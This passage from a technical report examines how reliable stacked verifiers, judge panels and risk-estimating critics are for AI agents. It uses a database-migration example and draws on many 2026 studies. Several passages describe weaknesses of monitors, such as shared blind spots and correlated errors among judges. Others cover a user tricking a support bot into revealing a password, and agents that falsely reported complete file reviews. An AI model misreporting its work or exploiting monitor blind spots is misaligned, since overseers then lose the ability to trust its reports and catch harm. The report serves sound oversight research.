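Suppose the company's verifier has the blind spot from the last column, so that about 11 of the 100 unsafe changes always pass, and that every check rejects 5% of the safe changes that reach it. The unsafe share of accepted changes falls from 3.4% after one check to 1.8% after two and 1.6% after three. A fourth check makes almost no difference, and from the fifth on the share rises, reaching 2.1% after ten. It rises because the same 11 or so unsafe changes keep passing while each check rejects more of the safe ones, leaving 539 of the original 900 after ten checks.

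Han shows that this can happen without a complete blind spot. In one example, half of the answers are right at the start, and a check accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of right answers among those accepted peaks at 78.7% after five checks. After 20 it falls to 62%, whereas the formula for independent checks predicts almost 100%. At the sixth check, the wrong answers that passed the first five are accepted 78% of the time and the right ones 76%. An extra check helps only if it accepts the remaining right answers more often than the remaining wrong ones.

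Some real verifiers have true-accept rates below 67%. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write programs to verify the work of agents. The programs accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions, depending on the model that wrote them.

Han suggests that false rejections stop reducing accuracy when the solver can try again, because they then only cause delay. This seems too optimistic. As with resampling, if new attempts are no better than the old ones, the share of accepted answers that are right stays the same.

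### An argument that failure falls exponentially

Watts and Sokol (2026) reach a much more hopeful conclusion in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. In their method, Repeated Checking with Regeneration, a solver writes a response and several copies of a checker vote on it. If enough approve, the system returns the response. Otherwise the solver writes a new one and the checkers vote again. Watts and Sokol prove that with well-chosen numbers of checkers and required approvals, the failure rate falls exponentially as the system uses more compute.

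The proof's one condition is that the response with the highest approval rate is safe. Suppose checkers approve the best safe response 90% of the time and the most convincing unsafe one 60% of the time, and the system requires 75% approval. With 20 checkers, the unsafe response passes about 13% of the time. With 200, it passes less than once in 100,000 times, while the safe one almost always passes.

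Both theories assume that some bad responses are more likely to pass the checks than others, and that the verdicts on any one response are independent. Watts and Sokol also assume that the most-approved safe response has a clearly higher approval rate than every unsafe one, and more votes make that gap easier to detect. Han assumes that some bad responses have approval rates arbitrarily close to 100%, which leaves no gap. Watts and Sokol's assumption also fails if the checkers have a blind spot and always approve some unsafe response, because no safe response can have a higher approval rate than that.

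The proof also concerns one task at a time. Each of the company's migrations is a new task, so the condition would have to hold for every one. A handful of migrations with a convincing unsafe script would keep the overall failure rate from falling toward zero. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the condition when the number of possible responses is enormous.

"Solver, Verifier and Critic" tested the method on one prompt for each of two tasks, using six checkers and requiring at least four to approve an answer. In the first task, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a math problem. Without checkers, GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong final answer in 62 of 100 tries. With them, 15.6% of 1,000 returned answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. In the second task, a user tried to trick a customer-service bot running on GPT-3.5 into revealing a password. The bot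 revealed it in 11 of 50 tries without checkers and in 3.2% of 1,000 returned responses with them.

The paper's two formulas for the failure rate came close to these results. The simpler one uses one approval rate for all bad responses and predicted 15.5% and 2.2%. The second uses a separate approval rate for each sampled response and predicted 17.2% and 4.2%. The second is the better guide for a builder, because the simpler one doesn't account for the most convincing bad responses being the most likely to get through.

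The more extreme predictions go far beyond the data. For the math problem, the second formula predicts a failure rate of one in a trillion at 109 times the cost of an unchecked answer. But the formulas are based on samples of only 50 or 100 responses per task. If the solver wrote a bad response one time in 1,000 and the checkers always approved it, that response would probably not appear in a sample that small, but it would keep the failure rate at about one in 1,000 or higher.

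### Hiding the answer key from the verifier

It is hard to find out what a verifier misses, because in ordinary use nobody knows which accepted answers are wrong. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) used math problems with known answers. A cheap model solved each problem. The verifier saw the problem and the solution, but not the answer key, and decided whether to accept the solution or pass the problem to a more expensive model. Afterwards, the researchers used the key to count the wrong solutions that the verifier had accepted.

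Their "blind-spot rate", the share of wrong solutions accepted, is what this report calls the false-accept rate. The verifier judged each solution only once, so the results can't separate errors it always accepts from those it sometimes accepts. A high rate shows that the first check is weak, but not how much a second check would help.

When GPT-4o-mini verified answers to school math problems, its false-accept rate rose from 0.12 for the smallest solver (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.55 for one with 14 billion. The rates for the three largest solvers were too close to rank. Rajput and colleagues attribute the rise to stronger solvers making subtler errors.

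A better solver also makes fewer mistakes, so the overall result may not be worse. Take two solvers with invented error rates. If the weak one is wrong half the time and the verifier accepts 12% of its errors, 6% of all tasks end in an accepted wrong answer. If the strong one is wrong 10% of the time and the verifier accepts 55% of its errors, 5.5% of tasks do. The better solver barely reduces the share of accepted wrong answers, so a company that upgrades its solver should measure again how often the verifier accepts errors.

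On harder problems with a 7-billion-parameter solver, replacing GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-4.1 as the verifier cut the false-accept rate from 0.42 to about 0.05. But GPT-4.1 sent 46% of the problems to the expensive model, and Rajput and colleagues conclude that removing the blind spot cancels the savings expected from the cheap solver.

That conclusion puts too much of the blame on the verifier. The solver was wrong on 39% of these problems, so even a perfect verifier would have rejected 39% of its answers. GPT-4.1 rejected 46%, of which about 37 points were wrong answers and only about 9 were correct ones. It therefore rejected around 15% of the correct answers, which is substantial, but most of the rejections came from using a solver that was too weak for the task.

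### When the verifier also measures the results

Rajput and colleagues also tried to improve the solver over time. Whenever the verifier rejected a solution, a stronger but expensive model supplied a new one, and the researchers trained the solver on these corrections. They hoped the solver would make fewer mistakes each round and need the stronger model less often.

The training made the solver worse at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and with all three models that supplied corrections, including one from the solver's own family. In some runs the solver eventually got everything wrong, because training on the hardest problems, written in another model's style, had broken the format of its answers.

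The system's own figures did not show the decline. For the 7-billion-parameter solver, the verifier estimated an error rate of about 3% among the returned answers in every round, while the true rate, according to the answer key, ranged from 14% to 32%. The verifier's estimate leaves out the errors that the verifier accepts, so it can't show that those errors are becoming more common.

Each training run used a single random seed, so the exact path from 14% to 32% could be due to luck. The gap between 3% and even the lowest true figure is much too large to be luck. The comparisons between solvers and between verifiers involved no training, so this weakness doesn't affect them.

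Even successful training would probably leave many of these errors, because it corrects only the mistakes the verifier catches. In a simulation where the solver improved, the error rate of returned answers fell from 33% to 25% and then stopped falling, while the verifier's estimate stayed below 5%. The database company therefore needs a figure that doesn't depend on the verifier. An engineer could examine a random sample of accepted changes each month, or the company could trace every outage to the change that caused it.

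### How often different models err together

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) directly measured how often checks on agents miss the same actions. Of the 560 actions in its data that a check should block, two Claude models each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. The formula for two checks then gives a correlation of 0.43, somewhat higher than the 0.3 in the running example. Judges from different companies showed no clear advantage over judges from the same company.

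A program that matched actions against written rules shared far fewer misses with the models. It missed 13.4% of the actions, but it and one of the two models both missed only 1.3%, close to the rate expected if their errors were independent. Yang could not establish that the program and the models err independently, because there were too few shared misses. A check that shares few misses with the models can still be poor, and the program missed 53% of the actions from areas its rules didn't cover.

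A check's own error rate can be a misleading measure of what it adds to other checks. Yang found that extra rules for cloud services cut the program's miss rate by a fifth but caught none of the actions that a panel of three model judges had missed.

A different model can still be a better second reviewer than another copy of the first. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two reviews by that model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so part of the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer. A cheap model from another company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

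Larger panels run into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

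At this correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation was 0.44 for models from the same family, only slightly higher than the 0.39 for models from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

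Some of these errors are disputable, since the correct label was the one most of 100 people chose, and people often disagree about such sentences. But even where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes.

Better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Some wrong answers tempt almost everyone, so random choice is a low baseline. In this set and a larger one of 349 models, the more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When the study used some models to grade others, the graders tended to overrate models weaker than themselves,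 because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in the study, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 math problems (5.2%). A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. Its prediction was accurate for two models but got worse as the group grew, as it would if all the models shared a blind spot.

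Results from multiple-choice tests probably make a panel of checkers look more reliable than it would be for writing a migration script, which has no list of options. Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every model got wrong, presumably because with enough models at least one guesses correctly. With the options removed, there were 10 questions out of 79 that no model got right.

Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, even when each gives the same answer every time it is asked. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and a set of Claude models all failed 6 of 46 science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, each tended to repeat it. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

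How cautious a model is may matter as much as who made it. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that look for false citations, the models that rarely raised false alarms mostly agreed with one another, so adding another cautious model provided little new evidence. A builder choosing a second model should look for one that catches what the first misses, which requires testing both on the same examples. A check that draws on different evidence, such as a trial run on a copy of the database, may be better than any second model.

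### Estimating the correlation from two verdicts

A builder can estimate the correlation for a particular solver and verifier without a large experiment. Han shows that two verdicts on each of the solver's errors are enough. For the company, the procedure would be:

1. **Collect unsafe changes that the solver really proposed.** Planted errors, or those of another solver, may be easier to spot. (Tsui's finding that models overlook errors in their own output is one reason to expect this.) The company must also find the unsafe changes without using the verifier, for example through random audits, because a collection of the verifier's past rejections would leave out its blind spot.
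2. **Run the verifier twice on each one.** The runs should be separate, with the usual randomness switched on. If the system simply returns a stored verdict the second time, the two will always agree and the correlation will come out as 1.
3. **Count the acceptances.** Let N be the number of unsafe changes, n₁ the number accepted exactly once and n₂ the number accepted both times.
4. **Calculate the two rates.** The false-accept rate is a = (n₁ + 2n₂)/(2N), and the correlation is r = (n₂/N − a²)/(a(1 − a)).

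Suppose the company runs the verifier twice on each of 200 unsafe changes, and the verifier accepts 31 both times and 58 only once. Then a = (58 + 62)/400 = 0.30 and r = (0.155 − 0.09)/0.21 = 0.31. A second run of the same verifier would let through about half of the unsafe changes that passed the first.

With 200 errors, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.17 and 0.45. With 50, the range would be roughly 0.03 to 0.59, which is too wide to base a decision on. At a base rate of 10%, a random audit would have to examine about 2,000 changes to find 200 unsafe ones, so it makes sense to start collecting unsafe changes long before anyone proposes a second check.

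This correlation applies only to repeating the same verifier. To assess a different second check, the company should run both checks on the same unsafe changes and count how many pass both. This method works even if the two checks have different error rates. The company should then run both checks on a few hundred safe changes to see how much good work the second check would reject.

Finding a blind spot takes many more runs. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per error were hardly enough to distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, but 50 were. The company can avoid most of those runs by rerunning the verifier only on the 31 changes it accepted twice, since any errors in the blind spot will be among them. It can then show the changes that pass every time to an engineer, who may be able to write a rule that catches them.

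## Getting a risk estimate from a critic

Some unsafe changes will pass every check, however many the company adds, so it also needs a critic to estimate the risk of each accepted change. A model's estimate of how risky a migration is depends on what counts as going wrong, how long the company waits to see whether it does, and what the model knows, so simply asking for the risk isn't enough.

### Fixing the question

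A precise question about the orders table is: "Given the script, the size of the table, the current traffic and the record of similar migrations, what is the probability that this migration will lose data or interrupt ordering within 24 hours?" It specifies an event, a period and the available information, and changing any of them can change the answer a lot.

The event can be the outcome of one step or of the whole task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has agents estimate, at every step, the probability that the whole task will succeed, because the final outcome is clearer than the correctness of a single step. But the company also needs a separate estimate for any step that nobody can undo, because an agent could delete the wrong backup and still finish the migration.

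The period matters because small risks add up. If each step causes harm with probability h, independently of the others, the probability of at least one harmful step in T steps is

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ.

With h = 0.1%, the total risk is 4.9% over 50 steps and 9.5% over 100. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which uses this formula, states that doubling the number of steps more than doubles the risk, but the formula gives slightly less than double. Still, a hundred changes with a 1% risk each have a 63% chance of causing at least one incident.

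There is good evidence that the critic shouldn't rely on the solver's summary. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tara Research Team, 2026) reports tests in which agents built on 12 models were asked to review sets of files. The agents left some files unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. A critic that read only the final report would therefore have been misled about more than half of all runs.

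### Failure, harm and expected loss

A change can fail without doing harm, and it can do harm while working exactly as planned. Expected loss is the probability of harm multiplied by the average cost when harm occurs. Here are invented figures for three changes:

| Change | Chance of failing | Chance of harm | Average cost of harm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build an index on the orders table | 20% | 1% | $2,000 | $20 |
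| Correct 5,000 customer addresses | 2% | 5% | $1,000 | $50 |
| Drop the old orders table | 0.5% | 0.5% | $400,000 | $2,000 |

Building the index is the most likely to fail, because it may run out of time, but the database would then discard it. The address corrections nearly always run, but some of the new addresses may be wrong, which would send parcels to the wrong places. Although dropping the old table is the least likely to fail or do harm, it has by far the highest expected loss, because any orders missing from the new table would be gone. An administrator with time to review only one change should therefore review the table drop, which a critic that estimated only the probability of failure would have ranked last.

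*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* splits expected harm into the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", or how much the action can affect. This follows the way banks calculate losses on loans. Severity depends partly on the chance of noticing the harm in time and repairing it, so a backup can be worth more than a better critic. Suppose the company keeps a backup of the old table and has a 90% chance of noticing missing orders in time, then an 80% chance of restoring them. It would avoid the loss 72% of the time, and the expected loss from dropping the table would fall from $2,000 to $560.

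The company probably knows its costs better than a model does, so it makes sense for the critic to estimate the probability and for the company to keep a list of costs. Where nobody can put a price on the harm, a severity scale may help. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the actions of hijacked agents from L0, no harmful effect, to L6, a chain of escalating harms. A completed action that affects only the user is L2 if it is reversible and L3 if not. Effects on other people or shared data are L4, and gaining extra privileges is L5. These levels are only ranks, so multiplying them by a probability would be meaningless. The order is also debatable, since an easily reversed edit to shared data ranks above the permanent loss of a user's own files. Nearly all the database company's changes affect shared data, so it would need a finer scale.

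Most studies of critics measure task failure, because benchmarks come with tests that detect it. These studies provide only indirect evidence about how well a critic would estimate harm.

### Five ways to obtain a number

| Method | Access needed | Cost of an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a number in words | Any model | One call, or more if the critic investigates |
| Read token probabilities | A provider that reveals them | Nothing extra, or one short call |
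| Sample repeatedly and count | Any model | Usually 5 to 10 calls |
| Train a probe on internal activations | The model's weights and thousands of labeled cases | Almost nothing after training |
| Show the critic similar past actions | Any model and a record of outcomes | One longer call, plus labeling each finished run |

### Asking agents whether they will succeed

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested the first method on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and another agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success. This agent could read the code but not run it. It gave estimates at three stages:

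- **Before the work**, it saw the task description and the existing code.
- **During the work**, it saw the record so far, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- **After the work**, it reviewed the finished patch. One version of the prompt asked for the probability that the patch was correct, and another told the reviewer to look for bugs first.

The average estimates were:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
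|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 75% of the steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Review that looked for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **True success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

The estimates also barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, is 0.5 for guesswork. For ordinary reviews it was 0.58 with GPT (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.70), 0.55 with Claude (0.42 to 0.67) and 0.51 with Gemini. Estimates made before the work did slightly better, at 0.62 with GPT (0.50 to 0.75), 0.64 with Claude (0.49 to 0.78) and 0.53 with Gemini, even though the agent had less information.

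Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent put the chance of success at 45% before starting, because the solver would have to know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a neat patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. The explanation is reasonable, but with only 22 to 35 successes per model, the intervals overlap heavily, so the study can't establish that early estimates are better, or even that most of these estimates are better than guessing.

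During the work, confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. It fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so an alarm triggered by falling confidence would mostly have interrupted runs at random. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38 in failed ones.

Asking the reviewer to find bugs helped more. In ordinary reviews, reviewers gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of success. When they looked for bugs, that share fell to 45%. One of the failed patches was a one-line fix that added a missing field. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success, while the bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would drop the field again and gave it 25%. Looking for bugs also more than doubled the cost, from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

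For GPT, however, the new prompt lowered every estimate, by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures. Rescaling the ordinary estimates with a simple formula reduced the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between estimates and observed frequencies, to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-hunting. This is less impressive than it sounds, because estimates with so little information mostly end up near the overall success rate once rescaled. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Larger drops on failures would be an improvement, but neither model's difference is statistically significant.

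A preference for their own work doesn't seem enough to explain models' overconfidence. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. GPT's patches succeeded more often in the main study, so both models may have been partly right to rate them higher.

### Whether newer models do better

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. In August 2026, the model listed 100 conjectures and estimated its probability of settling each one, with every estimate at least 50%. The researchers excluded 13 for reasons such as an existing solution or an unclear statement. The model's estimates for the other 87 averaged 61.7%, but it settled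 only nine of them, or 10.3%.

Part of this gap arises because the model chose only problems it rated above 50%. If its estimates contain random errors, such a list will include many that are too high. But the gap is much too large for this to explain all of it. The ranking was still useful, since the model settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, though with only nine successes the true value could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.9.

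*Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success before they started command-line tasks. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder benchmark, the models lowered their estimates, but their success rates fell further, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points. The estimates are therefore likely to become less reliable when a company gives its solver harder work.

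*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of prompting for confidence, and all three gave estimates that were too high. It suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have already chosen. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kaddour and colleagues found similar overconfidence before any work had begun. *Uncertainty Decomposition* and Khaitan and colleagues both treat such estimates as useful for ranking but not as probabilities. A ranking may be enough to decide which migration to review first, but not to apply a 5% limit.

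### Token probabilities and repeated sampling

A language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Perplexity, the simplest measure, combines the probabilities of the tokens in a proposed action into one score for how predictable the text was. P(True) is the probability the critic assigns to the word "true" when asked whether the action is correct.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic Experience Bank*, compared these and other methods on agents' actions. The critic had to estimate, before each action, the probability that it would advance the task. These are results with GPT-5.4 on recorded web tasks and on command-line tasks:

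| Method | Web: ECE | Web: AUROC | Command line: ECE | Command line: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Number in words | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Number in words after reasoning | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| P(True) | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Five samples | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Record of past actions | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because two methods, the number stated in words and the five samples, used their own actions instead of the shared set. Even so, perplexity is clearly a poor guide to consequences. A command that drops a table is short, common and easy to predict, whether or not anyone has copied the table first. On the web tasks, the actions with the most predictable text were more likely to be wrong.

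Token probabilities can give better estimates on questions with a definite answer. In *When Does an Agent Know It Is Lost?* (Mao, 2026), averaged token probabilities from the small model Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 14% on a set of math exam questions, compared with 17% when the model rated its own answer. But even providers that offer these probabilities may not return them reliably. In one test by Zeng and colleagues, the provider returned none for 46% of GPT-5.4's calls, even though they were requested.

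Repeated sampling works with any model. The company could ask the critic ten times whether a migration will cause an outage, and if the answer is yes three times, use 30% as the estimate. This takes ten times the computation and measures how consistent the critic is, so a danger that the critic always misses gets a risk of 0%. The estimates are also coarse. Ten samples can give 0% or 10% but nothing in between, which is little help in deciding whether a migration is below the company's 5% limit. (The five-sample method in the table avoids this by weighting the samples with token probabilities, but it then needs access to those as well.)

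### Reading the model's internal activations

When a model has finished reasoning about a case, each of its layers holds a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of one layer's activations. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes on thousands of cases in which a judge model had compared two answers. They chose the weights so that the output would be close to 1 when the judge's verdict was right and close to 0 when it was wrong.

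The probe outputs the probability that the judge's verdict is correct, so a critic would have to convert it to a risk estimate. If the probe gives 90% for a migration, the risk is 10% when the verdict is "safe" and 90% when it is "unsafe".

With Qwen 32B as the judge, the ECE was:

| Method | Cases like the training data | JudgeBench, new and hard | RewardBench, new and easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in words | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.027 |
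| Majority of ten samples | 0.137 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| Probe | 0.028 | 0.059 | 0.106 |

The probe needed about a tenth as much computation as sampling. It did worst on RewardBench, where the judge is nearly always right. A judge that always reports near certainty looks well calibrated there, while the probe was too cautious. Radharapu and colleagues see this caution as an advantage when mistakes have serious consequences. But if most of the company's changes are routine, a probe this cautious would needlessly send many of them to the administrator, so the company should train a probe on its own mix of changes.

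A probe also needs the model's activations, which rules out models available only through a provider's interface. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) fits a probe to coding agents instead of judges, and predicts success from their activations at each action, averaged over the whole run. This average is available too late to prevent a harmful action early in the run.

### Showing the critic how similar actions turned out

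An engineer who has watched several migrations lock a busy table will be wary of the next one. The Critic Experience Bank gives a critic similar experience without retraining it:

1. Before each action, the critic estimates the probability that the action will advance the task.
2. When the task is over, a model reads the whole record five times and marks each action as productive or unproductive. The majority decides.
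3. The system stores the action, the situation, the result, the mark and the critic's original estimate.
4. For each new action, the system finds the two productive and two unproductive actions that are most similar in task, situation and wording, and shows them to the critic.

The record may include, for example, a similar action that the critic rated at 90% and that then achieved nothing. On the web tasks with GPT-5.4, the ECE was 0.32 without the record and 0.18 with it. The ECE was 0.24 with only productive examples and 0.22 with randomly chosen ones. The record starts empty, and its advantage was still growing after 150 tasks. The examples took up 644 of the 2,061 tokens in the critic's average prompt, so they made each call longer but not several times more expensive.

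Zeng and colleagues report that their method had the best or tied for the best ECE, Brier score and AUROC in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. The estimates are still not good probabilities. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between estimates and outcomes. On the web tasks, it was 0.206 with GPT-5.4. Always answering 19.4%, the true share of productive actions, would have scored 0.156. A constant answer would also have beaten the method on the other three benchmarks. But a constant can't rank actions, and finding the right constant takes labeled data that the critic didn't have.

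Better estimates also only slightly changed which mistakes a reviewer would catch. In a simulation, a perfect reviewer corrected the three actions with the lowest estimates in each web task. This raised the share of fully correct tasks from 2.1% to 23.7% with the record, and to 22.8% with plain estimates in words. Choosing actions that were actually wrong would have raised it to 34.9%.

How well calibrated the estimates appear depends heavily on the definition of "productive". The original rule for the web tasks counted every action that differed from a human's as unproductive, even a harmless alternative. Zeng and colleagues therefore also had a more lenient model label the actions. In a test on live websites, this reduced the ECE of the plain estimates from 0.53 to 0.19, slightly better than the 0.20 for estimates made with the record. The plain estimates themselves had not changed, so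 much of their apparent overconfidence came from the original definition.

For the database company, the marks would have to record harm instead of progress. Harm is rare, so the record may hold few relevant examples for a long time. The record also won't include whether a blocked change would have done harm, so a critic that overestimates risk won't be corrected. The company could test for this by running some of the blocked changes on a copy of the database.

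### Using the worst plausible case

All the methods so far aim for the most accurate estimate, which may turn out too low. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead look for an upper limit on the risk. They imagine a committee whose members have different theories about the world, all consistent with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The average of their estimates could be too low if that member is in the minority, but the highest estimate can't be, because it is at least as high as the right member's.

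The highest estimate of all would usually be absurd, so the method leaves out implausible theories. It ranks the theories by their probability given the data, and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. The limit is then

risk ≤ the highest P(harm | action, theory) among the theories it keeps.

Suppose the critic considers three theories about the migration:

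| Theory | Probability given the data | Risk of an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the rows never locks the table | 60% | 1% |
| It locks the table for a few seconds | 30% | 4% |
| It locks the table until the copy is finished | 10% | 30% |

The average risk is 4.8%, just under the company's limit of 5%, so an ordinary critic would let the migration run. With α = 0.05, the method keeps all three theories and its upper bound on the risk is 30%, so the migration stops. With α = 0.2, it drops the third theory and the bound is 4%, lower than the average.

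Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the limit holds for every action at all times if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's probability before any data. The proof works because data generated by the true theory rarely count heavily against it. The chance that the theory's probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ, and the method keeps the theory as long as its probability stays above that level. But if the true theory started at one in a million and δ is 5%, α has to be below one in 20 million, and some very far-fetched theories can then block an action.

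The proof also assumes that the true theory is among those considered, that the system can calculate all the probabilities exactly, and that every theory gives a definite probability of harm. None of these assumptions holds for a language model judging migrations. A second version of the result, for independent observations, does not require choosing α, but it holds only after an unspecified amount of data.

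Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated ten-lever slot machine that explodes if a reward is too high. With a small α, the system blocked nearly every pull, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging over the theories. At high values of α, it usually underestimated the risk of the levers that mattered most, which had a 50% chance of exploding.

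Bengio and colleagues name several open problems. Nobody knows how to limit the overcaution or how to calculate the probabilities efficiently for realistic theories. A neural network could approximate them, but its errors might be dangerous, and a solver might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a related guardrail called Scientist AI, which would reject any action whose estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold. It also points out that an estimate becomes undefined when it depends on a scenario with practically no chance of happening. It suggests rejecting questions about such scenarios, especially if harm could result.

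In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a guardrail that compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does nothing. This makes sense for the company, since postponing a migration can also cause an outage if the disk is filling up. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way. But the proof doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, which would worry a database company most. They also list requirements for preparing the training data but don't give a finished algorithm.

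LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, still says only that it expects the system to provide guardrails. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026. In the meantime, a company can use the same idea, though without the guarantee. It can ask its critic to list the ways a migration might go, with the plausibility and risk of each, and involve the administrator if the risk of any plausible one exceeds the limit.

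## Measuring whether the critic's estimates are calibrated

One outcome is weak evidence about a risk estimate. If the critic gives a migration a 20% risk and the migration goes smoothly, the true risk may still have been 2%, 20% or 60%. The company can check the critic only by comparing its estimates with how often things went wrong across many changes.

Suppose the critic estimates the risk of each of the solver's 1,000 changes. To check the estimates, the company runs every change on a copy of the database under realistic traffic. The company counts a change as having gone wrong if it loses data or interrupts service within 24 hours, as 100 of them do. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the critic only gives risks of 2%, 20% or 60%.

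### The reliability table

A reliability table groups changes with similar estimates and compares each group's average estimate with its observed rate:

| Estimate | Changes | Expected to go wrong | Went wrong | Observed rate | Plausible range for the true rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 16 | 40 | 5% | 3.7% to 6.7% |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 30 | 20% | 14% to 27% |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 30 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
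| All | 1,000 | 76 | 100 | 10% | |

In the expected calibration error (ECE), each group's gap counts in proportion to the group's size:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N)·|oₖ − pₖ| = 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.024,

where nₖ of the N changes are in group k, pₖ is their average estimate and oₖ their observed rate.

The average error of 2.4 percentage points comes entirely from the 800 changes with the lowest estimates, where the true risk is about 2.5 times the critic's estimate. These are the changes that the company's 5% limit lets through unattended. The problem is easy to miss in the average because ECE measures gaps in percentage points, so a true risk of 5% estimated at 2% counts the same as a true risk of 53% estimated at 50%. The company should therefore read the rows below its limit before any summary figure.

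A quicker check, which needs no groups, is to compare the average estimate, 7.6%, with the share of changes that went wrong, 10%. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that the calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between these two averages. In this example the error equals that difference, because the critic never overstates the risk. If it overstated some risks and understated others, the averages could match even though the estimates were poor.

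### Why ECE cannot rank critics

A critic that gives every change a 10% risk has only one row in its reliability table. In that row, 100 of 1,000 changes went wrong, so its ECE is 0. This is lower than that of the company's critic, even though it gives a routine index the same risk as a migration that will lose orders.

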